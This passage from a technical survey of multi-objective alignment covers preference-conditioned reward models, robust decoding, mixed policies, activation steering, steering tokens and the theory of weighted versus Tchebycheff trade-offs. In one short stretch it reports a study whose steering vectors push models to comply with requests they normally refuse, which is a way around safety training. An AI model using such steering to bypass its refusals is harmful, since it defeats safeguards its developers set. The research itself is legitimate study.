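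Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced the separate reward models with one that takes w as input. They built the weights into its adapter:

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\,\big(B_1W_1A_1+B_2\,W_2(w)\,A_2\big)$$

The first product is the same for all preferences. In the second, a single linear layer computes a small matrix W₂ from w, and W₂ is placed between the two large matrices of an ordinary adapter, B and A. An adapter of rank 4 normally pairs each column of B with one row of A, which gives four pairs. The middle matrix allows all sixteen possible pairs and adds almost no parameters. Panacea's adapter is the special case where the middle matrices are diagonal and the user's weights appear directly on the diagonal.

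As in COS-DPO, training minimises the weighted sum of the objectives' comparison losses for randomly drawn w. Training on both objectives together lets the model learn that an ending excellent for one objective and terrible for the other is mediocre overall. If PARM learned the weighted reward exactly, the guided policy in the two-token example would start with the token a 42% of the time, much closer to the correct 27%, although some error from mixing tokens would remain.

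Lin and colleagues tested these methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B. PARM reached a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 99.3 for GenARM, 90.0 for MOD and 69.8 for averaged parameters. Its weighted reward, averaged over the weight settings, was 2.59, compared with 2.15 for MOD and 0.80 for GenARM. PARM trained for two epochs and each GenARM reward model for one, so the comparison favours PARM somewhat. The design of PARM's adapter also mattered, since a Panacea-style adapter of similar size reached a hypervolume of only 101.8.

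*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adapter that uses the weights to rescale and shift features shared by all objectives. It also adds a second loss that treats the response with the higher weighted reward as the better one in each pair. In the paper's tests, UniARM's hypervolume was 129.2, compared with 109.0 for PARM. Without the second loss, UniARM reached 123.5, so most of the gain came from the adapter.

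### Values for prefixes and the worst weights

FUDGE's idea of predicting how a text will turn out also works with rewards. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) score complete responses written by the reference model, then train a value function for each objective to predict the final score from every prefix. Each value function estimates the average reward the text would receive if the reference model finished it.

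These averages can be added across objectives without error, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. In the two-token example, both objectives average 0 after *a* and 1 after *b*. Using these values in the exact rule gives *a* the correct probability, 0.27. But with all the weight on the first objective, the result is still 0.27, while the correct probability is 0.91. The error arises because the average counts both endings of *a* equally, even though a guided model would rarely produce the bad one.

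Son and colleagues use the value functions for users who give no weights at all. Their method, RMOD, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\;\lambda\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

V_i(π) is the expected value on objective i if π writes the next piece of text, and λ plays the role of 1/β. The software repeats four steps until the response is complete:

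1. The reference model writes 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. The value functions score every candidate on every objective.
3. A short iterative calculation finds the weights under which these candidates offer the least.
4. The candidate with the highest weighted value under those weights joins the response.

For the four invented replies to the hunting question, a very large λ makes the worst weights about 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness. At those weights, the list with legal cautions scores slightly higher than the refusal and is chosen. The lower of its two scores is 6, while no other reply has a lower score above 4. If λ is small, the weights stay close to equal.

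In a test with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a response won if the lower of its two ratings beat the lower of the reference response's. RMOD won 59.1% of the time. The same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%, so most of the improvement over the reference model came from the value functions and the choice among candidates. Both methods performed worse as the number of objectives grew to ten.

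*Swiss-Knife* (2026) also chooses among longer pieces of text, namely reasoning steps. It combines the objectives by comparing candidates in pairs, and includes a proof that errors in the rewards have a limited effect on these comparisons, whereas a tiny error can change which candidate has the top score.

### Training the branches together

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train the specialists inside the mixture. Their method, PRISM, has one positive branch per objective and one negative branch, which learns to produce responses that fail on any objective. The logits are combined at each token as

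$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k\,z_k^{+}-\gamma\,z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

Here α_k is the weight on positive branch k and γ is the strength of the negative branch. All branches are the same language model with different learned prefixes. Unlike the other methods, which leave the base model unchanged, PRISM also trains this shared model. The positive branches update the shared parameters, but the negative branch updates only its own prefix, so that the shared model does not learn from bad responses.

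Training responses are sampled from the mixture, and each positive branch learns from its own objective's score on them. This addresses the problem in the two-token example. After a, an equal mixture chooses both endings equally often, so a averages zero on each objective, while b scores 1, and both branches learn to favour b. But if training uses only one set of weights, the branches learn which beginnings suit that mixture, and these may be poor choices under other weights.

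The measured benefit was small. PRISM's accuracy on a test of calling software tools was 53.5%, compared with 52.5% when each branch wrote its own training responses. On the Alpaca prompts, PRISM scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the best method that combined the rewards.

The largest reported gains were on science questions, where one reward was for correct answers and the other for following a required format. For one model on the harder question set, PRISM scored 81.3% on formatting, compared with 27.7% for the best competing method, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 33.0% compared with 30.8%. For another model, Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points, but this includes a PRISM average given as 58.5 when the three figures behind it average 47.6. With the correct average, the lead is 2.6 points.

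In a test of control, each of three positive branches in turn had a weight of 0.55 while the other two had 0.25 each. Each of the three measures (correctness, format and length of reasoning) was highest when its branch had the larger weight. The test covered only these three settings, so the results do not show how smoothly behaviour changes between them.

### The cost of each token

The methods differ in how much has to run before each token appears. With N objectives, the requirements are:

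| Method | What runs during generation |
|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | one model |
| MOD | N specialists |
| GenARM | the base model and N reward models |
| PARM and UniARM | the base model and one reward model |
| RMOD | the base model on 16 candidates, and N value functions |
| PRISM | one model on N + 1 copies of the text |

The additional networks can be much smaller than the base model. Lin and colleagues guided a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models for three objectives. Writing 512 tokens took 48.4 seconds with GenARM's three reward models and 39.0 seconds with PARM's one, so each extra reward model probably added about five seconds. Xie and colleagues used seven-billion-parameter reward models to guide a 13-billion-parameter model. Writing 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with GenARM and 8.7 seconds with either PARM or UniARM.

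Small reward models also reduce the compute needed for training, because the large model doesn't need fine-tuning. On a general test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter GenARM reward model gave a 70-billion-parameter model more than 70% of the improvement it gained from DPO training.

PRISM processes its branches as one batch. Liang and colleagues say that this keeps the delay per token the same as for a single pass, but the computation and memory still grow with N + 1. A provider whose hardware is already busy would therefore serve fewer requests.

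RMOD took 3.28 seconds to write 100 tokens, about ten times as long as ordinary generation, which took 0.32 seconds. Finding the worst weights added little of that time, since the same procedure with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on RMOD's responses. The resulting model won 57.9% of comparisons by the same worst-rating measure and wrote at the ordinary speed, but its trade-off between objectives was then fixed.

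## Adding several steering vectors to a model's activations

A developer can also steer a frozen language model by changing its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes to predict the next token. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its result to that list. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the token's list at one or more layers while the model writes.

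The usual recipe compares two sets of texts. For formality, the developer runs the model on formal and informal texts, records the activations at one layer and averages each set. The steering vector d is the difference between the averages:

$$d=\frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x\in D^{+}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x\in D^{-}}h(x),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,d$$

Here h is the activation, D⁺ and D⁻ are the texts with and without the attribute, and α is the strength. A strength of zero restores the original model, and a negative strength can push the text in the opposite direction. Steering takes one addition per token at each steered layer, so it hardly slows the model down. For two attributes, the simplest method adds α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ to h.

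### Whether strengths can serve as weights

The strengths are similar to the entries of a preference vector, but they do not have to sum to one. They set both the balance between objectives and the size of the change, as the exponents wᵢ/β do in the formula for the best policy.

At the very end of the network, the resemblance is exact. The last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row u_v for each token v, and the results are the logits. Adding steering vectors just before this step gives

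$$p_{\text{steered}}(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\,\prod_i \exp\!\big(\alpha_i\,u_v\cdot d_i\big)$$

Each vector multiplies a token's probability by its own factor, and the strengths are exponents on these factors. But a fixed vector gives a token the same factor wherever it appears, so it can favour "furthermore" over "lol" throughout a reply but cannot favour refusing one question and answering the next. Vectors in earlier layers can have effects that depend on the context, because the remaining layers process them together with the rest of the activation. Their effects separate into factors only approximately, and only when the strengths are small.

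A mean-difference vector represents how a model's activations differ between two sets of texts, and contains no information about reward. Adding formality and brevity vectors at equal strength therefore does not specify how much formality to trade for brevity.

### Building the vector from rewards

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, compute the vector from rewards instead. Their method collects a small batch of the policy's past decisions and the rewards that followed. For decisions that the policy made itself, the vector is

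$$d=\mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b_t)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

where a_t is the action taken in state s_t, G_t is the total reward from that step on and b_t is the usual reward in such a state. The first factor plays the role of the advantage in PPO, but the gradient describes changes to the activation instead of the parameters.

This formula is linear in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, and b_t uses the same weights, then

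$$d_w=\sum_i w_i\,d_i$$

If the steering vectors for separate rewards are computed from the same data, adding them in the proportions w gives exactly the vector for the weighted reward, for the same reason that small parameter updates for separate rewards add up. Steering strengths in these proportions are therefore a preference vector, since they set the relative weight of each reward.

The method sets the overall strength from a budget ε for the KL divergence between the steered and original policies:

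$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{d^{\top}F\,d}}$$

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly small changes in the activation affect the action probabilities. If dᵀFd is 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, the strength is 2. Doubling the strength would use about four times the budget. Calibrating each vector separately changes the balance between them, much as normalising each reward does. To keep the weights w, a developer would have to add the vectors before calibrating the sum.

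Poupart and colleagues first tested Policy Gradient Steering on a small grid with two routes to a goal. They trained a policy only to reach the goal, and it took the upper route 43% of the time. They then tried to make it prefer that route. With mean-difference steering, it took the upper route 41% of the time, and with two other methods based on contrasting activations, 45% and 49%. Policy Gradient Steering raised the figure to 82%, close to the 86% from fine-tuning, and did equally well with only one example of each route.

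The contrastive methods failed because the policy's input at the fork is the same square whether it goes up or down next, so its activation is the same in both cases and the difference is zero. Averaging over whole journeys gives a non-zero vector, but that vector describes the squares the policy reaches after choosing. The gradients for "up" and "down" differ at the fork even though the activation is the same.

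Two replies to the same prompt also have the same activations until the first token where they differ. This is probably less of a problem for attributes like formality, since activations that represent the text so far as formal are likely to make the next word formal too.

The researchers tested combinations of vectors on a chess policy that predicts human players' moves. They made one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic and a reward of 1 for the correct move. With only the matching vector active, the average log-probability of the correct move rose by 0.40. With all three active, it rose by 0.80, which makes the correct move about 2.2 times as probable. Fine-tuning the same layers gave gains of 0.38 and 0.81, but required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152.

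All three chess rewards favour finding the right move in a tactical position, so the vectors' effects reinforce one another. The test does not cover conflicting objectives, where weights matter most, and it uses every vector at full calibrated strength. In simulated football, a vector for passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, with large variation between matches. All these experiments used game-playing policies, not language models.

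### Reward-based steering before the output layer

The nearest equivalent for language models, by Entesari and colleagues, adjusts the activations just before the output layer. For each prompt, the model writes a batch of responses and a reward function scores them. The software then updates a separate steering vector for every position in the response, and the model writes another batch. This takes 256 or 1,024 responses per prompt, depending on the model.

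A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the vectors from changing the model's predictions too much. For small changes, the divergence at one token is about half the variance of the changes in the logits. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.02. Raising both by 0.2 gives a divergence of zero, because the probabilities stay the same. A penalty on the length of the vector would not account for this difference.

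On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the method reached an average reward of 9.60 with a KL divergence of 47.5. Without the penalty, the reward was 9.31 and the divergence was 162.2. Penalising the vector's length instead kept the divergence below 1, but the reward fell to 8.39, lower than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 ordinary responses. Across seven combinations of model and task, the method had the highest average reward in five and tied for first in a sixth. These figures are for the best response found during the search. On the conversational task, the same reward model was used to guide the search and score the responses, so the gains may partly reflect its errors.

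The experiments used one reward at a time. The same procedure could use a weighted sum of rewards, but it would have to repeat the search for every prompt whenever the weights changed.

### Interference between vectors

Most research on steering language models still uses mean-difference vectors. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested plain addition of steering vectors on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made vectors for the language of the reply, for brevity and for complying with requests the model would normally refuse. Language steering worked best in early layers and failed at every strength in the latest layer tested, while steering for brevity and compliance worked best in middle layers. The researchers gave all vectors the same length, yet the best strengths were 4 to 8 for Llama models and 40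 to 80 for Qwen models, so a strength can only be interpreted for a specific model and layer.

When the researchers added each vector at a layer that suited it, combining the language and compliance vectors beat prompting on average for all four models. Prompting is a weak baseline here because safety training teaches models to refuse such requests however the user words them. Combining the language and brevity vectors generally did worse than prompting. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the model was asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is, and it replied with one line of ungrammatical German that never mentions herd immunity.

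Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles). The slight overlap between the language and brevity vectors in late layers might explain their poorer results, but this evidence is weak because the researchers added the vectors in early and middle layers.

Orthogonal vectors can also interfere. Language models commonly rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a steering vector of length 10 is orthogonal to it. Their sum has length 14.1, so after rescaling, the original activation and the steering vector each contribute 71% of what they would alone. Adding a second steering vector of the same length, orthogonal to both, reduces each of these contributions to 58%.

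In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) measured such damage in two Llama models. Their vectors were also nearly orthogonal, but the researchers added them at every layer. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength and 41.6% with two.

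Steering too strongly also makes text less fluent. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model towards Italian and asked it to name two types of desert. Steering only the first token produced "Due", the Italian word for "two", but the model continued with "to the arid climate", as if "Due" were an English word. Constant steering at strength 1 gave a good Italian answer, while strength 4 gave a jumble of Italian words.

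Dynamic activation composition sets the steering strength separately for each token. It compares the model's predictions without steering to those with steering at strength 2, using only the most likely tokens. The strength is the KL divergence between the two, capped at 2. When steering towards Italian, for example, the strength drops towards zero once the reply is clearly in Italian, because steering then barely changes the predictions.

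When the researchers combined a language with informal or unsafe content, this method usually gave the best balance of control and fluency. But it calculates each attribute's strength without accounting for the other vector. The user also cannot adjust the strength, so they cannot ask for a reply that is only slightly informal.

### Adapting vectors to the context

*K-Steering* also changes the direction of the steering. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) train one small network to recognise several attributes from a model's activations. During generation, the software shifts the current activation, much as PPLM does, to raise the network's average score for the requested attributes. The network is non-linear, so the direction of the shift depends on the activation. A weighted average would let a user set priorities, but the researchers used equal weights.

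They built two datasets for the test, one with six conversational tones and one with ten debating styles. A second classifier, reading the model's final layer, measured how much steering raised the average probability of the requested attributes. The table gives the results for tones on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model:

| Tones requested | K-Steering | Averaged steering vectors | Largest possible gain |
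|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The last column follows because the classifier's six probabilities sum to one. The probabilities of three requested tones can therefore average at most one third, and they start at one sixth on average. K-Steering achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of the possible gain, so the shrinking scores are not evidence that it struggles with more tones.

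A language model acting as judge gave less favourable results. Oozeer and colleagues selected the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences between K-Steering and averaged vectors. The judge agreed with the classifier about the better method in 10 of the 15, but in only two of the five cases with three attributes. When they applied both methods at every layer, neither was clearly better. K-Steering also needs careful tuning, since its best strength was 0.7 at layer 4 and 25 at layer 27.

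Gurgurov and colleagues keep the directions fixed and train a *gate* for each vector. At every layer, the gate calculates the strength from the current activation:

$$\alpha_\ell = g_\ell\cdot h_\ell + c_\ell$$

where g_ℓ and c_ℓ are the only trained numbers. For a combination of attributes, the researchers first train each gate alone. They then train the gates together on text that has all the attributes, with all the vectors active, so each gate can adjust to the changes the others make.

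Their test covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal, informal, funny and serious, which gave 126 combinations. The score is the harmonic mean of measures for the language, the behaviour and usually relevance to the question, so a reply that fails on one measure scores badly overall:

| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
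| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Vectors at constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT, which rotates activations | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

The gates trained together also scored at least 80 on every model when tested on 108 combinations of three attributes. They damaged the models' knowledge less than constant vectors did, averaging 63.9% on the knowledge tests compared with 41.6%. The comparison with prompting is somewhat uneven because the gates trained on examples of each combination and the prompted models did not. Every new combination needs its own training run.

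The trained strengths would also work poorly as weights. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, two gates had the same sign 71% of the time when trained separately, but only 39% of the time after joint training. After joint training, one gate often subtracts its vector while the other adds its own, even though the user wants both attributes. Training adjusts the gates to make the combined text more probable, so their values do not measure how much each attribute matters.

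### Steering tokens

A developer can also train vectors that are added to the model's input. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train an artificial token for each behaviour. They place the token after the prompt and adjust it, keeping the model frozen, until the model responds as if it had been given an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish". They then train another token on pairs of behaviours to mean "and", keeping the behaviour tokens fixed.

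A program can check all 15 behaviours, which include five languages, ranges of word counts and styles of capitalisation. The "and" token was trained on combinations of 11 behaviours, and the other four appeared only in the test. On pairs with at least one of those four, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied both requests in 76.9% of replies with steering tokens and 71.8% with written instructions. Adding activation vectors instead satisfied both in only 0.5% of replies and produced mostly broken text. The scoring is strict, since a reply of 51 words fails a request for 10 to 50.

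The learned "and" helped. Without it, the steering tokens succeeded on 62.1% of these pairs, and with the ordinary word "and" on 66.4%. It also worked for three behaviours, with an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 54.0% for instructions. However, the order of the tokens affected these results more than the order of the instructions did.

Steering tokens did not beat instructions on every model. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they satisfied 39.5% of the new triples, compared with 40.2% for instructions and 52.9% for both together. Each token is either present or absent, so a user can request a range of lengths but cannot give length a weight of 0.2.

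### Comparison with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on a much larger range of concepts, one at a time. It used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, as in the tests of Mancelle-3B, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. To avoid favouring methods with a strength setting, Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

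Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning. A steering vector trained to both detect and produce the concept scored close to them. Mean-difference vectors did worse, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the last result. They report that sparse autoencoders steer almost as well as AxBench's fine-tuned adapters when labelled examples are used to choose and name the features. However, fine-tuning ranked below prompting in AxBench.

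## Which trade-offs the weights can reach

Researchers disagree on whether sweeping the weights from one extreme to the other produces every worthwhile trade-off. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a weighted sum provably misses parts of the Pareto front. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy on the front is the best one for some weights. The disagreement comes down to which policies count. The argument for full coverage has four premises:

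1. A policy may choose its responses at random.
2. The average rewards that such policies can achieve form a convex set. If two outcomes are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them.
3. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum.
4. One model can represent the best policy for every set of weights.

### What randomness adds

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies have to be deterministic. Suppose a model can give a full answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal that scores 0 and 2, or a compromise that scores 0.8 on both. None of the three dominates another, so if the model must always give the same response, the compromise is on the Pareto front. But no weights make it the best choice. For any weights that sum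 to 1, the compromise scores 0.8 and at least one of the others scores 1 or more.

If the model can flip a coin between the full answer and the refusal, it averages 1 on both objectives. The coin flip dominates the compromise, so the compromise is no longer on the front. The new front is the straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and every point on it maximises the equally weighted sum.

Language models normally sample their tokens, so they satisfy the premise about randomness. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, each prompt gets one fixed response. But a model that fully answers half of many similar prompts and refuses the other half still averages about 1 on both objectives.

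Convexity is easy to see for whole responses, because the average reward is linear in their probabilities. It is less obvious for a policy that works token by token. Suppose one policy always writes "Sorry" and then refuses. Another always starts with "Deer" and lists animals, but if it found "Sorry" already written, it would continue "for the delay" and give the list anyway. Averaging their next-token probabilities produces a refusal only 25% of the time, because half of the replies that start with "Sorry" turn into lists. To get an even mixture of the two policies, one has to weight each by the probability that it would have written the text so far:

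$$\pi(v\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(h)\,\pi_i(v\mid h)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\,P_i(h)}$$

Here α_i is the share of policy i in the mixture and P_i(h) is the probability that policy i writes h. After "Sorry", the second policy has a weight of zero, so the refusal always follows.

Lu and colleagues prove that the set of achievable outcomes is convex for decision problems in general, including those where a policy sees only the current state. They note that researchers had believed for over a decade that this set was irregular. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the shape in more detail for problems with finitely many states and actions. The front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. With two objectives,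 any point on the front is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

### Coverage without control

Through any point on the edge of a convex set runs a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights for the point. Every point on the front therefore maximises some weighted sum, but several points can share the same weights.

In the example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 can lead to any point between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and any other weights lead to one of the two ends. A user who moves the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 therefore gets refusals below 0.5 and full answers above it. At exactly 0.5, training could return any mixture of the two. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to corners of the front, and that a tiny error in the weights is enough to miss every point between them. Luo and Pappas likewise say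 that trying all the weights is not enough to construct the front.

Lu and colleagues remedy this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which makes a mixture worth more than the average of its parts. The KL penalty has this effect in language models. For any weights, the formula for the best policy gives exactly one distribution over responses, which changes smoothly with the weights. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, β is 1, and the weights are equal, the policy gives the full answer 35% of the time, the refusal 35%, and the compromise 29%.

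The penalty also reduces the policy's average on each objective to 0.94, slightly below the coin flip's. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the average to 0.99, but the policy then produces the compromise only 6% of the time.

### Whether a coin flip serves the user

A user who asks for equal weights probably expects something between a full answer and a refusal, but the coin flip always gives one or the other. This matters if the user cares about each reply rather than the average outcome.

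Suppose the user values an outcome by its lower score, because a reply that fails on either objective is useless to them. The two ways of applying this rule give opposite results:

| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each reply's lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Researchers call the first criterion *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who can use the first criterion and consider average journey time if early days make up for late ones, but needs the second if they must be on time every day. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a patient who will have a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average over many patients.

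Most users of a language model are in a position closer to the patient's. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends the second criterion when each run of the policy serves a different user, because a good outcome for one user does not make up for a bad outcome for another. A provider that monitors average helpfulness and harmlessness over millions of replies may reasonably use the first criterion.

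A chatbot's operator could want replies to be good on average and also want no single reply to be dangerous. Mertens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which workers who handle toxic substances can be harmed by a high dose in one day, a high total over a month or a high average over years. They argue that existing methods optimise for only one of these timescales.

The two criteria agree if the user's preferences are a weighted sum. A user with equal weights then values the coin flip at 1 and the compromise at 0.8 under either criterion, and is just as happy with a certain refusal as with the coin flip. No preference vector can express the preferences of someone who prefers the compromise to the coin flip.

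One response to this problem is to compare whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes and Verstraeten, 2021) builds on first-order stochastic dominance, under which one policy beats another only if everyone who prefers higher scores would agree. The coin flip does not beat the compromise under this definition, because the user who values the lower score disagrees. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly extends the Pareto front to distributions of outcomes. *UC-MOA* (2025) applies the idea to language models by conditioning them on utility functions instead of raw weights.

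The second criterion is also simple to train for in language models, because a developer can combine the scores of each finished response by any rule, such as taking the lower of two scores, and then train as usual.

### Minimising the largest shortfall

*Tchebycheff scalarization* is a common alternative to the weighted sum. It starts from an ideal point z, usually the best achievable score on each objective separately, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

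$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i-V_i(\pi)\big)$$

V_i(π) is the policy's average reward on objective i. In the example, z is (2, 2). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 1 for the full answer and for the refusal, 0.6 for the compromise and 0.5 for the coin flip, so the rule still selects the coin flip when applied to average rewards. Applied to each reply separately, it selects the compromise whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

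Even when applied to averages, the rule gives the user more control than a weighted sum. On the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a weight of w on helpfulness produces a policy that gives the full answer with probability w. A user who asks for 80% helpfulness therefore gets a full answer 80% of the time, whereas a weighted sum would give one every time. Qiu and colleagues show the same contrast with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They also prove that Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even among deterministic ones.

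The maximum ignores every objective except the one furthest behind, which can cause ties. A reply with scores of 0.8 and 1 dominates the compromise, but at equal weights both have a largest shortfall of 0.6. The smooth version avoids such ties by taking all the shortfalls into account. It maximises

$$u(V,w)=-\tau\log\sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(z_i-V_i)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the formula approaches the original rule. As τ becomes very large, it ranks policies like a weighted sum, as *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

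Kubo and colleagues proved in May 2026 that the smooth rule removes the ambiguity of weighted sums. If all the weights are positive, there is exactly one best list of average rewards, and it lies on the Pareto front. Every point on the front is the best one for some weights. If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, the best rewards change by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

The proof covers tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions and let the policy be set separately for each state. A language model shares its parameters across all texts, and Kubo and colleagues offer no theory for that case. Their result also concerns average rewards, so it does not show whether each text balances the objectives or the model randomly favors one objective in some texts and another in others.

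Their algorithm is nevertheless close to ordinary RLHF. In each round, it trains the policy on a weighted sum of the objectives with a KL penalty. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it uses the previous round's policy as the reference model and shifts the weights towards objectives with a large weighted shortfall. A neural-network version had the best average rank on hypervolume among recent methods across eight standard game and control tasks. Kubo and colleagues did not test it on text.

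Tchebycheff scalarization also needs an ideal point, which developers usually have to estimate. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which used an estimate that changed during training, found the smooth version the most robust option when the front was highly non-convex. Errors in the estimate change which trade-off a given set of weights produces. In the example, if a developer sets the ideal point at (4, 2) instead of (2, 2), equal weights produce a full answer every time instead of a coin flip. Such errors are likely with reward models because their scores have no natural maximum.

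### Equal steps in the weights, unequal steps in behaviour

A KL penalty smooths the switch from refusals to full answers but does not make it even. In the three-response example with β at 0.2, the best policies have these averages:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness | 0.97 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

In SURF, Jiang and colleagues measure this unevenness as the *traversal speed*, which is how fast the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes. For a single prompt with a KL penalty, their formula amounts to

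$$v(w)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}\;\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[r_1(x,y)-r_2(x,y)\big]$$

where w is the weight on the first objective. The variance is large when the policy is torn between responses that favour different objectives, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same response. In the example, the outcome moves about 80 times as fast at equal weights as at a weight of 0.9.

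Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled along the front, or *arc length*. Dividing by the total length gives Φ(w), the fraction of the front covered so far. To get evenly spaced outcomes, one chooses evenly spaced fractions and looks up the weight for each:

$$\Phi(w)=\frac{\int_0^w v(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\,dp},\qquad w_n=\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{n}{N}\Big)$$

For five settings in the example, this gives weights of about 0, 0.43, 0.5, 0.57 and 1. The average helpfulness at these weights is 0.00, 0.45, 0.97, 1.50 and 2.00.

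The speed is not known in advance for a real language model, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy briefly at each, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. From these it estimates Φ, moves the weights and continues training from the existing policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives and under certain regularity conditions, the error in Φ shrinks to a remainder caused by the limited number of weight settings. This remainder falls with the square of the number of settings.

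They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and rewards for quality and faithfulness:

| Measure | Averaged adapters | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in the gaps between neighbours | 1.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 161 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The variation is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The improvement in the last row is uncertain because SURF's ratio had a standard deviation of 5.4 across ten batches of 64 prompts. SURF trained a separate adapter for each setting, but the same map could convert a user's slider position into weights for a single preference-conditioned model.

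Whether the spacing is even depends on how one measures distance. Multiplying one reward by 10 would stretch the front in that direction and change which weights are chosen. The spacing also applies only to averages over prompts, so on any one prompt the reply may still switch abruptly from an answer to a refusal, at a weight that differs from prompt to prompt.

### What a single network can represent

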